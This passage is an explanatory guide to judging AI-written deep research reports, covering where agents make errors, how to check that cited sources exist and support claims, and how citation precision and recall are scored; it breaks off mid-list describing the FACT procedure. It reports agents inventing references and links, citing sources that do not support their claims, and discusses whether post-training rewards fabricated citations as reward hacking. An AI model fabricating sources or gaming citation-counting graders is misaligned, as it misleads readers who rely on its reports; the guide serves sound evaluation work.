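# How to evaluate AI-written research reports for substance rather than polish

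## What AI research reports are and what has to be checked

An AI research report is a long, cited document that an AI system, usually called a deep research agent, writes after finding its own sources. A user types a question and gets back something that resembles a human analyst's work, with headed sections, tables, and a link or footnote after many statements. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the launch post for ChatGPT's version, describes an agent that works for 5 to 30 minutes and draws on hundreds of online sources. Google's *Gemini Deep Research Agent* describes a similar product that can also search a company's private data.

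A literature-review agent does the same job for scholarship, searching academic papers and writing a survey of a field. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a review of how researchers test such systems, describes AutoSurvey, a 2024 system that retrieves papers, builds an outline, and then writes and revises individual sections.

The companies that sell these agents tell users to check the output. At launch, OpenAI conceded that its agent sometimes invented facts, could mistake rumor for authoritative information, and often failed to convey its uncertainty. Its user guide, *Deep research* (2025), last updated in September 2026, still advises people to review the underlying sources before relying on a report.

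### How an agent produces a report, and where errors enter

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), a paper on how misleading sources lead agents to false conclusions, models an agent's research as a loop. The agent keeps a "research state" containing its current plan, the evidence so far and its notes. At each turn it chooses one action (plan, search, read, analyze or synthesize) and adds the result to the state. After the last turn it writes the report from the state, which still contains any early mistake that was not corrected.

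The agent plans its research by breaking the question into smaller ones. The typical error at this stage is to drop a condition that the user set. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a job search in which the agent ignores the words "full-time". Its audit covered six agents on 100 tasks, most of them chosen because agents tend to fail them. Of the five agents whose planning was visible, OpenAI's ignored the smallest share of user conditions (4%) and an open-source agent from Salesforce ignored the largest (28%). Users can sometimes catch this error before the research starts. Google's developer page *Gemini Deep Research agent* describes a mode that lets the user edit the agent's plan first.

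**Search.** A search returns a ranked list of titles, web addresses and short snippets. The agent can search for the wrong thing or stop too soon. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent running on MiroThinker-30B made ineffective queries in 47 of 100 hard fact-finding tasks. On another set of 100 tasks, an agent running on GPT-5-mini stopped too early in 75. Both agents were answering short questions, not writing reports, but reports depend on the same kind of searching. Some products divide this step among several agents. In Anthropic's design, a lead agent makes the plan and sends other agents to search in parallel, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*.

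When an agent **reads** a source, it may rely on the search snippet without opening the page, or open the page and ignore what matters on it. Zhan and colleagues found that agents relied on what they had retrieved early, even when later material was more relevant. When information was equally relevant, agents ignored it more often if it appeared in few places than if many pages repeated it. This is a problem for research, where the important item may be a single correction to a widely copied figure.

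At the outline stage, the agent has to group its evidence under headings and decide what to do when sources disagree. It may ignore the disagreement or stray from the question. Open Deep Research, an open-source agent running on GPT-5, strayed from the user's instructions in 51 of the 100 report-writing tasks that Yu and colleagues gave it.

When an agent writes a report, it has to put text under every heading in its outline. Where the evidence is thin, the language model can fill the space from memory or make something up. In the same experiment, a different agent, Step-DeepResearch, did this in 80 of 100 tasks. GPT-5 assigned these labels, so the counts are rough. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) found a compatible result in about 1,000 reports. More than 39% of the failures arose in writing, notably through unsupported content that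 looked professional, and more than 32% arose in retrieval.

Finally, the agent **cites** sources for its statements, and it can cite the wrong one. Zhan and colleagues distinguished claims where the agent had the right source but cited another from claims that nothing it had retrieved supported. Together, these made up between 22% and 32% of each agent's claims, counting both its working notes and its report. This was a stress test, so the rates would presumably be lower for ordinary questions.

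### Polish and substance

Polish is what a reader can see without opening a source or knowing the subject, such as fluent sentences, orderly sections, neat tables and frequent citations. A reader has to check the report to judge its substance. The number of citations is a matter of polish, because only someone who follows them learns whether they support the text.

Polish in human work used to be weak evidence of substance. Writing clear, exact prose on a technical subject takes a person time and some command of the material, so authors who took care over the writing had often taken care over the research too. A language model can produce such prose quickly and easily even when the evidence is weak.

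In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the complexity of the writing in preprints (papers posted before peer review) with whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published them by June 2024. They used the preprints posted since 2023 from a collection of 2.1 million, and judged complexity by sentence length and syllables per word. Among papers without signs of AI assistance, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to be. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

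The study is observational and relies on guesses about AI use based on abstracts, and complexity is only one part of polish. People also wrote the papers it covers, before deep research agents existed. It is good evidence that the old signal is no longer reliable when people write with AI help. Extending that conclusion to reports written entirely by AI depends on the argument about the effort writing takes.

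Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025), in *LiveResearchBench*, scored research reports from 17 AI systems and found that presentation was only weakly related to internal consistency or to whether claims were linked to sources. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst presentation score, 51.9 out of 100, and the best consistency score, 76.5. Open Deep Research scored near the top for presentation (81.0) and for attaching citations to its claims (77.2), but its market analyses contained an average of 68 cases per report in which a cited page did not support the claim.

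### Five questions

Whoever evaluates a report usually has the finished text and no record of the steps behind it. The errors above therefore have to be found from the outside, by asking:

1. Do the cited sources exist?
2. Do they support the claims that cite them?
3. Are the claims true, and still true today?
4. What is missing?
5. Is the synthesis sound, meaning that the conclusions follow from the evidence taken together?

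A good answer to one is no guarantee of a good answer to the next. Consider this paragraph, in which everything is invented, including the studies:

> Coated windows cut the cost of cooling offices. Harmon (2019) measured a 12% fall across 40 buildings, and Ode (2021) found that staff complained less about glare. No city yet requires the coating (Petrov 2020). Cities should therefore require it in all new homes.

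If all three works exist, the paragraph has no invented references, the fault behind the public scandals over AI-written reports. But an evaluator who opens Ode finds a survey about room temperature that never mentions glare, so the source doesn't support the claim. If the paragraph said "heat" instead of "glare", every source would support its claim. The claim citing Petrov would still be out of date, even though it reports the source accurately, because Petrov was writing in 2020 and two cities have since made the coating compulsory.

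Once the agent corrects that too, each sentence about the evidence is true, but the paragraph still leaves out a larger study which found that the same coating raised heating bills in winter by about as much as it saved in summer. If the agent adds a sentence on that study but keeps its last line, nothing important is missing, but the reasoning is still bad because the winter costs roughly cancel the summer savings, and the evidence is about offices while the recommendation is about homes.

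### Claims, citations, precision and recall

A claim is a statement that someone can check, with enough context to make sense on its own. "It fell by 12%" becomes a claim when expanded to "Harmon measured a 12% fall in cooling costs across 40 office buildings." A citation links a claim to a source. A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, for scoring a report. An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares reports.

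A verifier decides whether one claim or citation passes a check, which is a narrower job than a judge's. Zhan and colleagues built a verifier that finds the passages most relevant to a claim, uses a small model to decide the clear cases, and sends the rest to a larger model. It was right on 95.2% of the claims in FEVER, a standard fact-checking test, and on 87.3% of those in a harder scientific set.

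Many scores are based on two fractions, precision and recall. Suppose 20 papers matter for a topic and an agent lists 8, of which 6 are among the 20. Its precision, the share of its list that is relevant, is 6 out of 8, or 75%. Its recall, the share of the relevant papers that it found, is 6 out of 20, or 30%. If it instead lists 40 papers and catches 12 of the 20, recall doubles to 60% but precision drops to 30%. Either number is easy to improve at the expense of the other.

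*TaxoBench* (2026) compares the papers that agents find with those that experts cited, and its results show the trade-off between recall and precision. Among seven agents, the best recall was 20.9% and the best precision was 29.4%. A retest with three newer agents raised the best recall to 25.1%, mainly because these agents listed more papers, which lowered their precision.

The same fractions apply to citations. Suppose a report has 10 claims and 12 citations. If 9 of the 12 citations support their claims, citation precision is 75%. If citations fully support 6 of the 10 claims, citation recall is 60%. Recall scores from different papers may not be comparable, because papers don't all count the same claims. Zhang and colleagues point out that AutoSurvey's version of citation recall covers only sentences that have a citation. If 3 of the 10 claims have no citation, the same report's recall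 under that method is 6 out of 7, or 86%.

### The main kinds of evaluation

*DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the criteria used in existing tests of deep research agents into four parts of report quality. These parts correspond roughly to the five questions as follows.

| Part of quality | What it covers | Usual way of scoring | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation quality | Clarity, sentence flow, organization | AI judge | None of the five |
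| Task compliance | The user's instructions and the coverage a reader would expect | AI judge with a rubric or checklist | What is missing? |
| Analytical depth | Reasoning, causal explanation, weighing of evidence | AI judge, often with a rubric | Is the synthesis sound? |
| Source quality | Whether sources support the claims, and whether the claims are true | Automated citation check | Do the sources exist and support the claims? Are the claims true and current? |

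The last row has a gap. Ben Avraham and colleagues found that most tests of source quality check only whether the cited page supports the claim, so a report that faithfully cites an obsolete page passes. They call the result a "Mirage of Synthesis" and argue that an evaluator needs its own search tools to detect it. They are promoting such an evaluator, but the point about obsolete pages holds regardless, and their experiments with planted errors support it.

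Rubric scoring is the most flexible method in use because a rubric can include anything from formatting to causal reasoning. Its quality depends on who writes the criteria and who applies them. Experts spent over 2,800 hours on the rubrics for the ResearchRubrics benchmark, while a language model writes those for DeepResearch Bench. In both benchmarks, an AI judge scores the reports and may favor good style.

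In a citation check, a program extracts each claim with its link, fetches the linked page, and uses a model to judge whether the page supports the claim. This method finds dead links and unsupported statements, but it does not detect anything the report left out.

Omissions are easier to see when a report can be compared with an expert's text on the same topic. SurGE, for instance, uses 205 human-written surveys. But a report can then lose marks just for differing from the expert's text. Zhang and colleagues describe a test of AI-built comparison tables in which columns missing from the human table were not significantly less useful than the others.

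The remaining method is to ask experts which report they prefer, or how good they think a report is. This comes closest to what a reader wants to know, but it is expensive, and an expert who likes a report may not have opened its sources.

The choice of evaluation method can change which system ranks higher. SurveyBench, another test that Zhang and colleagues review, rates the content of AI-written surveys and also gives a language model a quiz to answer from each survey's passages. Unsupported answers get no marks. Across 20 topics, a deep research agent scored higher than LLM×MapReduce-V2 for content (4.42 against 4.20 out of 5) but lower on the topic-specific quiz questions (1.97 against 3.19 out of 10).

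## Checking that the cited sources exist

A fabricated reference is a citation to a paper, web page or other work that does not exist. Checking for fabricated references comes first because an evaluator must open a source to judge what it supports. The check requires no knowledge of the subject, and software can do most of it, but the result depends heavily on how the software treats sources it cannot find.

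### The procedure

The steps below combine the methods of several recent audits. The steps for scholarly references mostly follow *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), which checked 9,281 references in 50 survey papers about language models. The steps for web links follow *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026).

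1. Extract the reference. Take the title, authors, year, venue and link from the report's original text or web page, not from a PDF. Converting a PDF to text can remove the space after an identifier and glue the next word onto it. The evaluator then tests an identifier that the agent never wrote.
2. Resolve the link or identifier. Many papers have a DOI, a permanent code that leads to the publisher's record. Check that the code works, then compare the registered title with the cited one, because a working code may belong to another paper. İlter found 30 references with this fault. For a web page, an error meaning "not found" is a bad sign, but "access refused" usually is not, since many publishers block automated visits. When Rao and colleagues tried such pages in a real browser, 99.7% were live.
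3. Match the title and authors in several bibliographic databases, such as Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. No database covers everything. Programs usually count the single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other and accept a match above some similarity, which İlter set at 85%. İlter also required each important word of the cited title to have a close counterpart, since one changed word can turn a title into that of a different paper.
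4. If a page is dead, look for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. An archived copy shows that the page once existed, and the evaluator can use it to check the claim. If there is no copy, the agent may have invented the address, or the archive may never have saved the page.
5. Label the reference as real, real with wrong details, fabricated or unverifiable. The last label is for cases where a search failed, a site refused access, or the source is of a kind that databases rarely cover, such as an internal report.

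İlter recorded "not found" separately from "not checked", so a database's failure to respond never counted as evidence against a reference.

### Wrong details and invented works

The hardest decision is between the second and third labels. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) treats a real work cited with the wrong year or venue as an error of detail and counts the reference as real. It treats a real title joined to a different work's authors as a fabrication, because nobody published the work that the reference describes.

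Where an evaluator draws the line between a flawed reference and a fabricated one can greatly change the result, because wrong details are common. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three models with web search the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for a complete reference to each. Only 50.9% of the references were correct in every field. Accuracy was much lower for recent papers than for famous ones, which suggests that the models often relied on memory even though they could search. An evaluator who called every flawed reference fabricated would report a fabrication rate of 49%, even though every paper existed. But some of these references had the wrong title, authors and venue, and Naboulsi's rule might well count those as fabrications.

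It can be hard to distinguish a fabricated reference from a real one with altered details. In one of İlter's cases, a survey cited Self-Refine, a real paper, with its correct identifier but with an invented list of authors and the words "with GPT-4" added to the title. İlter counted this as fabricated. Another reference had an altered title and the wrong first name for the lead author, but İlter counted it as a real work with altered details because a reader could still identify the paper. Reasonable people could classify either case differently. If evaluators record which fields are wrong as well as the label, others can reclassify the references without checking them again.

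### How often models invent references

Published rates range from 3% to 95%, largely because they describe different tasks. Some studies test models that list references from memory, while others test systems that search the web before answering, and only the systems that search resemble deep research agents.

The best-known figures are now out of date. Naser (2026) reports in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* that Walters and Wilder checked 636 references by hand in 2023 and found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Naser ran a larger test of ten later models in four academic fields. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 areas of computer science. Rao and colleagues checked the links in the answers that eight models with web search and two deep research agents gave to 100 research questions.

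| Study | Systems | What counted as invented | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 13 models, mainly from memory | No title at least 90% similar in databases or on the web | 14–95% of references |
| Naser | 10 models, from memory | A score below 80 out of 100 for matching title, authors and year | 11–57% of references |
| Rao and colleagues | 8 models with web search | A dead link with no archived copy | 3–9% of links |
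| Rao and colleagues | 2 deep research agents | A dead link with no archived copy | 3.5% and 13.3% of links |

Xu and colleagues found that DeepSeek's model invented 14% of its references, GPT-5 51% and Tencent's Hunyuan 95%. These rates are best read as how often the models invent references when working from memory. The researchers switched on web search for some runs, but it made no consistent difference, and the outside platform they used may not have activated the models' own search tools. They also required a fixed number of references, which pushes a model to invent some when it cannot recall enough suitable papers.

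Naser's fabrication rates are probably somewhat too high, because Naser counted every reference that scored below 80 as fabricated. When Naser had a model with web search check 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, 71 were real.

Both studies found that models are least reliable when citing recent work. In Xu and colleagues' test, the share of references that were invented rose from 28% for those dated 2000 to almost 99% for those dated 2025. All ten models Naser tested invented more references when asked for recent work than when asked for foundational work, probably because older papers appear more often in their training data. An evaluator with time for only a few checks should start with the newest references, at least when the system may have answered from memory.

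The two deep research agents differed greatly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research gave an average of 113 links per question, and 13.3% of them were apparently invented, since they were dead and absent from the archive. Its reports had nevertheless earned a top quality score on the benchmark that supplied the questions. OpenAI's agent gave an average of 41 links per question, of which 3.5% were apparently invented and another 6.6% were dead but archived. Those archived pages had once existed, so the agent or its search engine had presumably used out-of-date records.

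Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than models that search once, with pooled rates of 10.7% and 4.8%. But Google's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent invented links less often than most of the simpler systems. Two agents, both 2025 versions, are too few to show that longer research causes more invented links.

These figures also cannot be compared directly with those for references, because an agent may describe a real article but get its address wrong. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but the archive is incomplete, and a real page that went offline before the archive saved it counts as invented, which raises the rate.

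Agents can remove most dead links themselves. Rao and colleagues built urlhealth, a small program that tests a link and looks for an archived copy, and let three models use it while answering 435 questions. The share of links that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the program but often proposed the same bad links again. The program could not classify 10% to 20% of links, mostly because sites blocked it. As more agents use such tools, working links will become a weaker sign that the rest of a report is sound.

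### Whether training encourages invented citations

Models may fabricate references because they lack knowledge and guess, or because developers have accidentally trained them to. In post-training, the stage after a model learns from large amounts of raw text, developers teach it to follow instructions and to give answers that people or automatic graders prefer. If graders like answers that look well sourced and never check the sources, an invented citation scores as well as a real one. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure was meant to capture.

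Naboulsi tested this idea in a pre-registered study, publishing the predictions and planned analysis before collecting any answers. The 900 questions covered law, medicine and other academic research. A third concerned well-known works, a third obscure but real ones, and a third had no correct citation. Twelve versions of openly available models, taken from successive stages of training, answered every question from memory.

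On the questions about obscure works, the share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. The share of references that were fabricated is lower when an answer cites several works. Most of the rise came in the first stage, when models learn by imitating example answers. This stage involves no reward, which is evidence against the reward-hacking explanation.

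Changing only the prompt produced the clearest result. Across all the questions, 34% of the post-trained models' answers contained a fabricated citation when the prompt made no special request, compared with 74% when it asked for at least two academic citations. Asking for citations also invites longer answers, but length explains only part of the increase, because a prompt that asked for a long answer without mentioning citations produced a rate of about 45%.

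The three original models without post-training fabricated less when asked for citations, but mainly because they rarely cited anything. A fourth such model, which Naboulsi added later, behaved like the post-trained models and fabricated more.

Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most for obscure real works, where models should be most likely to invent. This did not happen in the original test or in a larger one with 15 models.

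In another experiment, Naboulsi trained a simple grader on surface features of citations, such as their number and whether the venues looked plausible. It preferred the post-trained model's answer in 86% of pairs. The grader was rewarding the number of citations, because when both answers had the same number, it preferred the post-trained model's answer only 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

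Naboulsi considers reward hacking possible but not proven. Post-trained models may instead be more obedient, and so supply citations on request whether or not they know any. Separating the two explanations would require varying the reward during training. The study also covers only fairly small models without search, so it provides no direct evidence about commercial agents. But it does show that giving reports credit for their number of citations favors the systems that invent the most, unless someone checks that the sources exist.

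### How far invented references have spread

People are supposed to check references before they publish, so the rates of nonexistent references are much lower in published work. The largest measurement, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, a library of biomedical journal articles.

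Even before language models, some references matched nothing in the databases because of typos, unusual sources or matching errors. Zhao and colleagues subtracted this earlier unmatched rate from the current one to estimate the share of references that were invented. By August 2025, the estimated share was 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers mainly social science and law. They estimate that the four collections would receive about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

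This design does not require deciding whether any particular reference is fake, but it assumes that nothing else made references harder to match after 2022. That is plausible, since the excess of unmatched references was larger in fields and papers with more signs of AI writing, though other causes are possible. The method also compares only titles, so it misses references that give a real title with the wrong authors.

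Most of the growth in invented references came from papers in which only a small share of references failed to match, so an evaluator who finds that the first ten references are real cannot assume that the rest are. In 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, about 85% of the apparently invented references remained in the published version.

A fake reference can start to look real once a published paper cites it, because Google Scholar creates entries for works that other papers cite, even when it has no copy of the work. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries that led to no real publication. Their pipeline accepted a reference if several papers cited the same title, so it would accept a fake that enough papers had copied. Xu and colleagues found 16 papers that cited the same work under the same wrong title. An evaluator should therefore look for the work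 itself, or a publisher's record of it, and not for other papers that cite it.

Consulting firms have published invented references too. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes Deloitte's 526-page health-care report for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which cost almost $1.6 million. The report cited nonexistent papers under real researchers' names. One of those researchers, Gail Tomblin Murphy, had worked with only three of her six listed co-authors. Deloitte said it had used AI for a small number of citations and stood by its recommendations. Earlier in 2025, its Australian firm had delivered a welfare report that cited nonexistent papers and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The firm later repaid part of the fee. In August 2026, TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI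 hallucinations and fake citations* described similar faults in several PwC reports.

The KPMG case shows why four labels are better than two. In October 2025 the firm released a report on AI agents in business, *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI* (Sherman, 2026, *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*). KPMG withdrew it after UBS, the NHS and others said its claims about them were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*).

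GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, examined the report's 45 citations. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian news article *ШІ-галюцинації знищили важливе дослідження* (2026), only five pointed to genuine sources as written. Another 28 used the names of real organizations or articles but had reworded titles and invented publication details, and 12 were too vague to verify. Forty citations were therefore unusable, but not necessarily all fabricated. Some of the 28 may be real works with badly wrong details, and the 12 belong under "unverifiable".

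### How detectors go wrong

İlter's study corrects the author's own January 2026 report that 17.0% of the references in the same 50 survey papers could not be traced. After a reader asked how the numbers fit together, İlter repeated the audit using the survey authors' source files and found that 13 of the 9,012 references that could be checked (0.14%) were fabricated.

The first audit extracted references from PDFs. Its program often treated the words after an identifier as part of it, then reported the resulting identifier as invented. It also mistook fragments of tables and captions for references. The second audit automatically confirmed that 652 of the 939 references the first had called phantoms were real, and none of the 939 was fabricated. The first audit's program extracted nothing from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 actual fabrications.

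The fabrications were still hard to find with better extraction. The automatic part of the second audit flagged 49 references as suspect, but only five of them were fabricated. It classified the other eight fabrications as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real papers. Nine of the 13 fabrications were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. Comparing authors flagged only two of those nine, and İlter found the other seven by reading the entries.

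The 0.14% figure may be a little low. İlter checked by hand only the 326 references the program had not settled, so a fake whose title closely matched a real paper's could have gone unnoticed. No second person checked the verdicts. Correcting for these weaknesses could not plausibly raise the rate to near 17%.

Naboulsi had similar trouble with automatic verification. A program that searched five databases agreed with human labels on only 46% of 50 citations. It could not distinguish nonexistent works from works missing from its databases. Naboulsi then added a language model with web search to review the doubtful cases, and agreement rose to 96%.

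High accuracy on the first sample is less impressive than it sounds, because 88% of the citations were real and a program that called every citation real would have scored 88%. Naboulsi therefore drew a harder sample of 150 citations with a higher share of fabrications. On that sample, the combined system was right 72% of the time, compared with 55% for calling everything real. It caught 78% of the fabricated citations, and 78% of the citations it flagged were in fact fabricated. Naboulsi alone supplied the human labels.

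The reviewing model also changed during the study. It classified 37% of the first 16,500 citations as fabricated and about 49% of the later ones, although the mix of citations was nearly the same. Anyone running a long audit should periodically run the same set of known references through the checker to see whether its results have changed.

Asking a model whether a reference is real is no substitute for looking it up. Xu and colleagues gave each of 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references to judge, and the average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The most accurate model, Baidu's ERNIE, rejected every invalid reference but also 44 of the 50 valid ones. For the reason given earlier, the models may not have had working search in this test, which could explain much of the gap between them and Naboulsi's reviewer.

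A checker can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms if fabrications are rare. Suppose that 14 of 10,000 references are fabricated, roughly the rate that İlter found. A very good checker catches all 14 and wrongly flags only 2% of the 9,986 real ones, which is about 200. It has then raised 214 flags, of which 14 are right:

14 ÷ (14 + 200) ≈ 7%

The other 93% of the works it flags are real, so an auditor who skipped the manual review would report a fabrication rate of 2.1% when the true rate is 0.14%.

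Xu and colleagues ran into this problem when they checked 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers at leading AI and security conferences. After they removed text-extraction errors, their program wrongly flagged fewer than one reference in a thousand. But only 739 (29%) of the 2,530 references it flagged were invalid, and 136 of those were real works cited with wrong details. Sixteen assistants needed about a month to sort through the flagged references.

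A flag is more likely to be right in an AI report, where fabrication can be far more common. If 1,000 of the 10,000 references were fabricated, the same checker would raise 1,000 correct flags and 180 false ones, so about 85% of its flags would be right. In a report with 41 links, the average for OpenAI's agent, a checker that wrongly flags 2% of real sources would raise about one false alarm. An evaluator can therefore look up every flagged source by hand before calling any of them fabricated.

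## Checking that each source supports its claim

After confirming that a source exists, an evaluator has to read it and decide whether it supports the claim it is cited for. Citing a real source for something it does not support is misattribution. It is harder to spot than a fabricated reference because the link works and the page is usually about the right subject.

### From a report to a list of verdicts

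The evaluator first splits the report into claims. Whole sentences are the easiest unit. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) extracts sentences and their links with an ordinary parser, which gives the same result every time because it involves no language model. But each sentence then gets only one verdict, even if it makes several claims. If a source supports only half of "The fund grew by 8% and now lends in 30 countries", both "yes" and "no" are partly wrong.

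Splitting sentences into single facts shows which part the source doesn't support, but it requires more verdicts, and a fragment such as "now lends in 30 countries" can't be checked until someone restores its subject. Splitting can also remove a causal claim. If "Sales fell because the price rose" becomes "sales fell" and "the price rose", a source could support both without any evidence that the price rise caused the fall in sales.

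The score also depends on whether you count whole sentences or separate facts. A sentence with five facts, one of them unsupported, scores 0 out of 1 as a sentence and 4 out of 5 as separate facts.

Next, the evaluator matches each claim to its citations. Reports often put a single citation at the end of a passage. Onweller and colleagues applied that citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage. This is fair if the agent took the whole passage from that source, but if some sentences were its own commentary, the source won't support them. Applying the citation only to the last sentence avoids that problem but leaves the earlier sentences without a source.

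The evaluator then fetches the text of each source, which is not always possible. In their *DeepTRACE* audit of public search and research systems, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues could not read about 15% of the pages, which were paywalled or missing, and left them out of their calculations. Onweller and colleagues counted a page as a broken link if it blocked their program. Listing unreadable sources separately is clearer, since the evaluator can't tell whether they support the claims that cite them.

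Finally, a person or a verifier compares the claim with the source text and decides whether the text supports it. Onweller and colleagues' verifier answered yes if the page supported the claim's facts or was consistent with them. It answered no if the page contradicted or did not mention them, or if the verifier was uncertain.

### Labels finer than yes or no

A yes/no label treats a slight exaggeration and a completely irrelevant source as the same failure. A 2026 competition on checking citations in scientific writing used four labels instead, which Li, Li and Wan (2026), in *NLPCC 2026 Task 10*, describe along with their own entry:

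| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Supported | The cited paper directly supports the claim |
| Overstated | The claim goes further than the paper's evidence |
| Same topic only | The paper is on the subject but lacks the evidence claimed |
| Irrelevant | The paper has little to do with the claim |

These labels are more useful to whoever has to fix the report. An overstated claim may only need softer wording, while a claim whose source only shares its topic needs a better source or should be cut. In one of the competition's examples, a paper tested a method on selected simulations and robot tasks, but the claim extended the result to diverse real-world domains and added the word "consistently".

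Software can learn to make these distinctions. When Li, Li and Wan tested their larger model on claims held back from its training, it labelled 352 of 375 overstated claims as overstated and only six as supported. But the test was easier than real use, because other claims about the same papers could appear in the training data. The model also made high-confidence errors when a claim shared wording with its source. For example, it accepted a claim that attributed one machine-learning method's mechanism to a different kind of system.

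A verifier can label a claim correctly without finding the right evidence. One model's three highest-ranked paragraphs included human-annotated evidence for only 79% of supported claims. An evaluator who uses a verifier should have it return the supporting passage and then read that passage, at least for the most important claims.

Legal research needs a different scheme, because a lawyer can describe a law accurately and still apply it to the wrong situation. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalCiteTrust*, score each citation in a Chinese legal report on three points:

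- **Existence:** whether the law or case is real.
- **Fidelity:** whether the report describes it accurately, including conditions and exceptions.
- **Applicability:** whether it supports the particular claim that cites it.

A report can cite a real law and describe it accurately, but still draw a conclusion the law doesn't support. For example, a law that lets tenants withhold rent when the heating fails doesn't show that they may withhold rent over a broken lift.

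The benchmark multiplies the three scores for each citation and averages the products:

trust = average of (existence × fidelity × applicability)

Because the scores on the three points are multiplied, a citation that scores zero on any of them gets a total of zero. A citation that scores 0.9 on all three gets only 0.73.

Li, Xie and colleagues tested seven systems on 72 research tasks. A deep research agent from Alibaba's Qwen team supplied the most legal authority but had the lowest trust score, 0.72. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave another Qwen model search tools one at a time. Searching laws raised its trust score slightly, from 0.77 to 0.80. Adding a search of court cases increased the amount of authority in its reports much more, but its trust score fell to 0.74. The model cited four cases across all its reports without search tools and 146 with both, so it had many more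 chances to misapply one.

Trust should not be the only measure of quality. Farui, a legal product, had the highest trust score, 0.91, but its reports covered only about 40% of what the tasks required. A report that cites no laws or cases automatically gets a perfect trust score of 1.0.

### Citation precision and recall

For most reports, evaluators can summarize their checks of whether sources support claims with citation precision (the share of citations that support their claim) and citation recall (the share of claims that are fully supported).

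*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), a study of a benchmark for scientific reports, counts partial support toward precision but not toward recall. The following example shows how much such rules matter. An invented report on free school breakfasts makes ten claims and cites six sources, A to F.

| Claim | Sources cited | What the sources contain | Fully supported? |
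|---|---|---|---|
| The scheme began in 2021 | A | The year | Yes |
| Sixty schools take part | A | The number | Yes |
| Each meal costs $2.10 | B, C | The price, in both | Yes |
| Attendance rose among younger and older pupils | B, D | Younger pupils in B, older pupils in D | Yes |
| Most parents approve | C, E | A survey of parents in C, the menu in E | Yes |
| Late arrivals fell and test scores rose | D | The fall in late arrivals only | No |
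| Fewer pupils missed school through illness | E | The menu | No |
| Other districts plan to copy the scheme | F | Another district's lunches | No |
| Teachers report calmer mornings | None | – | No |
| The scheme will pay for itself | None | – | No |

The report has 11 citations. Eight support at least part of their claim, so citation precision is 73%. Five of the ten claims have full support, so citation recall is 50%.

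A stricter version of precision comes from ALCE, a 2023 benchmark, and Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSurvey-Bench*, give its formula. Let *h* be 1 if a claim's citations, taken together, support the whole claim, and 0 otherwise. Recall is the average of *h* over all claims, with 0 for any claim that has no citation. Let *g* be 1 if a citation supports the claim by itself, or if the claim would lose its support without it, and 0 if the citation adds nothing. Then:

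citation precision = sum of (*h* × *g*) over all citations ÷ number of citations

Both citations for the price still get credit, since either source is enough. Both citations for attendance also still get credit, since the claim needs both. But the citation of D for late arrivals and test scores now gets no credit, because half of that claim has no support. Precision falls to 7 out of 11.

Other rules give still different scores for the same report:

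| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, counting partial support | 8 of 11 citations | 73% |
| Precision under ALCE's formula | 7 of 11 citations | 64% |
| Precision if each citation must support the whole claim alone | 5 of 11 citations | 45% |
| Recall over all claims | 5 of 10 claims | 50% |
| Recall over claims that have a citation | 5 of 8 claims | 63% |

Some papers also use "citation recall" for a different measure. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) uses it for the share of a published paper's references that the agent also cited, which is better called reference recall. In one experiment, a small agent scored 0.40 on that measure, while its sources supported 58% of the claims that cited them.

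### The FACT procedure

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, published 100 research tasks together with an automated citation check called FACT, which works as follows:

1. A language model lists each statement in the report with the web address it cites.
2. If several statements cite the same page for exactly the same fact, the model keeps only one of them.
3. A program downloads the text of the page.
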